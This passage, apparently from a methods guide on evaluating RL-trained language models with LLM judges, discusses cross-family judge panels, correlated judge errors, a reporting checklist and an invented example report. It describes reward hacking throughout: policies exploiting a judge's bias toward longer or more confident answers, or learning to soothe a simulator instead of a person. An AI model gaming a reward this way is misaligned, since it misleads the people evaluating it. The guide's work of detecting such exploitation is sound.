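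**A judge from another family.** Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients. A much larger Qwen model judged the training conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored the final ones. They chose a different family so that a shared style could not explain the scores. Claude gave their method 0.82 for caregiving quality, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Training and testing still used the same patient simulator, so a policy could score well by learning to calm the simulator without being able to calm a person.

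In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about medical images and explain its reasoning. MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, scored the explanations during training. To avoid what they call "circular evaluation", Zhang and colleagues used three other models as judges in testing. The judges read each explanation without seeing the image or the small model's answer, and inferred which option the explanation supported. The inferred option matched the small model's answer 97.3% of the time, up from 94.4% before reinforcement learning.

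A panel can also show that training made a model worse. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a larger Qwen model as the training judge, then evaluated it by averaging the scores of three outside models. All four existing methods in the comparison scored 1.3 to 1.7 points above the untrained model on writing tasks, but 0.9 to 2.3 points below it on roleplay. The paper's own method, which revises the reward system during training, improved the model on both kinds of task. Since an average can hide disagreement within the panel, a paper should also report each judge's score.

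In a blind test of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties (95% interval 66.7% to 78.3%). They judged how well the answers met the checklist, not whether the medical or legal content was correct. The six caregivers and four other experts who compared conversations for Song and colleagues also preferred the new method. Zhang and colleagues could check answers against the labels in the original image datasets, so their accuracy figures don't depend on a judge's preferences. Accuracy on new images rose from 90.9% to 95.1% with reinforcement learning.

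All of these checks test a finished policy. Testing a training method also requires changing the judge that supplies the training signal and retraining. Lv and colleagues did this by replacing the Qwen models in every judging role, and GEAR still led by 5.9 points. Liu and colleagues did it by switching from Skywork to GPT-4o-mini, which reversed the order of APL and XPO.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

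Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same web text, and because developers often train one model on another's answers or preference labels. Two judges may therefore both favour long, confident or neatly formatted answers. They may also use the same faulty checklist. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, even a panel of judges from three model families accepted more wrong answers after training.

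Bhattarai and colleagues point out that independent errors shrink when a judge averages over many checklist items, whereas correlated errors do not. The same is true of averaging over judges. If k judges have errors of equal variance, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

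Even a unanimous panel can be misleading, because judges that share errors agree more often and their agreement is less reliable. Suppose three judges each get 20% of comparisons wrong. If their errors are independent, they are unanimous 52% of the time, and 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. If half of each judge's errors instead come from a flaw that makes all three wrong at once, they are unanimous 73% of the time, and 14% of those verdicts are wrong.

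Zhang and colleagues' three judges all reached the same verdict on 86% of 1,000 test cases, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.874. These figures show that the judges applied the instructions consistently, but the figures would be the same if all three had misread the instructions in the same way.

To test whether two judges share errors, an experimenter can take pairs of equally good answers, pad one answer in each pair or add a confident false statement to it, and measure how often each judge prefers the altered version. If both judges usually prefer it, their agreement in favor of a policy that writes longer or more confident answers is only weak evidence that the policy is better.

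### A procedure for reporting

1. **State the question.** The oracle's own win rate is enough to show which method learns the oracle's preferences from the fewest labels. A claim about which policy people would prefer needs outside evidence.
2. **Name every model that gave a signal.** This includes models that wrote checklists, chose checkpoints or supplied part of the learner's reward model. AERO's reward heads use an encoder from PairRM, which its developers had already trained to compare answers. That earlier training contributes information that the label count omits.
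3. **Fix the second judge before training.** Fix its version and any length correction too. In the table of 8-billion-parameter results, SEA leads on raw AlpacaEval, AERO on two other measures and online DPO on style-controlled Arena-Hard, so anyone free to choose afterwards could name any of the three as the winner. It also helps to save every answer. OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4-Turbo version that AlpacaEval normally uses, and Singhal and colleagues had to use a later one.
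4. **Track both win rates over training.** Have both judges score the same answers at every checkpoint. A single comparison at the end cannot show when they began to disagree.
5. **Add length and capability checks.** Report the average length, the share of empty or cut-off answers, and accuracy on a benchmark with an answer key.
6. **Read a sample of wins.** Choose them at random, and add some on which the judges disagree. If 5% of wins share a flaw, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.
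7. **Report seeds and intervals.** Give the result of every run, and an interval for the difference between methods.

### An invented report

A team wants to know whether an active method, S, needs fewer labels than choosing pairs at random, R, and whether people would prefer the policy S produces. The team uses Skywork both to label the pairs and to compute the oracle win rate. The only other training signal comes from S's own reward heads. Before training, the team chooses a second judge from another model family to score the same answers to 1,000 holdout prompts. The team runs each method with five seeds, and the table gives the averages.

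| Labels | Method | Oracle win rate | Second judge's win rate | Average words | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | R | 58% | 55% | 205 | 61% |
| 10,000 | S | 62% | 58% | 210 | 61% |
| 20,000 | R | 63% | 57% | 215 | 61% |
| 20,000 | S | 68% | 62% | 230 | 61% |
| 30,000 | R | 66% | 59% | 225 | 61% |
| 30,000 | S | 74% | 57% | 390 | 58% |

At 20,000 labels, S leads by 5 points under both judges, with 95% intervals of 3 to 7 for the oracle and 2 to 8 for the second judge. At 30,000, it leads by 8 points under the oracle (6 to 10) but trails by 2 under the second judge (−5 to +1). The team reads 60 of S's winning responses from the last checkpoint and finds that 22 repeat their main point at length.

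The answer to the first question is yes, because S has a higher oracle win rate with 20,000 labels than R has with 30,000. The second judge's results cannot change this comparison.

For the second question, the results up to 20,000 labels are encouraging, since S wins more often under both judges and its answers are only slightly longer. After that, S's oracle win rate keeps rising while its win rate under the second judge and its benchmark accuracy fall. This and the padded answers suggest that S has begun to exploit the oracle's bias toward longer answers. The team has good reason to stop S at 20,000 labels, but because it used the second judge to choose that checkpoint, it needs new prompts to measure how good the checkpoint is.

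The team also asks people to compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from S at 20,000 labels and one from R at 30,000. The people prefer S 96 times and R 74 times, with 30 ties. S wins 56% of the pairs that were not ties, with an interval of 49% to 64%, so the team cannot yet claim that people prefer S.

Other results would have justified other conclusions. In each row below, S has the higher oracle win rate, and it is still rising.

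| Second judge | Other checks | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates rise, S ahead | Length and accuracy steady | S's advantage is not peculiar to the oracle, but human preference is still untested |
| Win rates rise, S ahead | Answers much longer, or accuracy falls | The judges may share an error, so the team should ask people before claiming an improvement |
| Win rates rise, R ahead | Length and accuracy steady | Both methods probably improve the policy, but their order depends on the judge |
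| S's win rate stays flat | Length and accuracy steady | Only the oracle rewards the change, or the second judge is too noisy to detect it |
| S's win rate falls | Any | S is probably exploiting the oracle, and an earlier checkpoint may be better |
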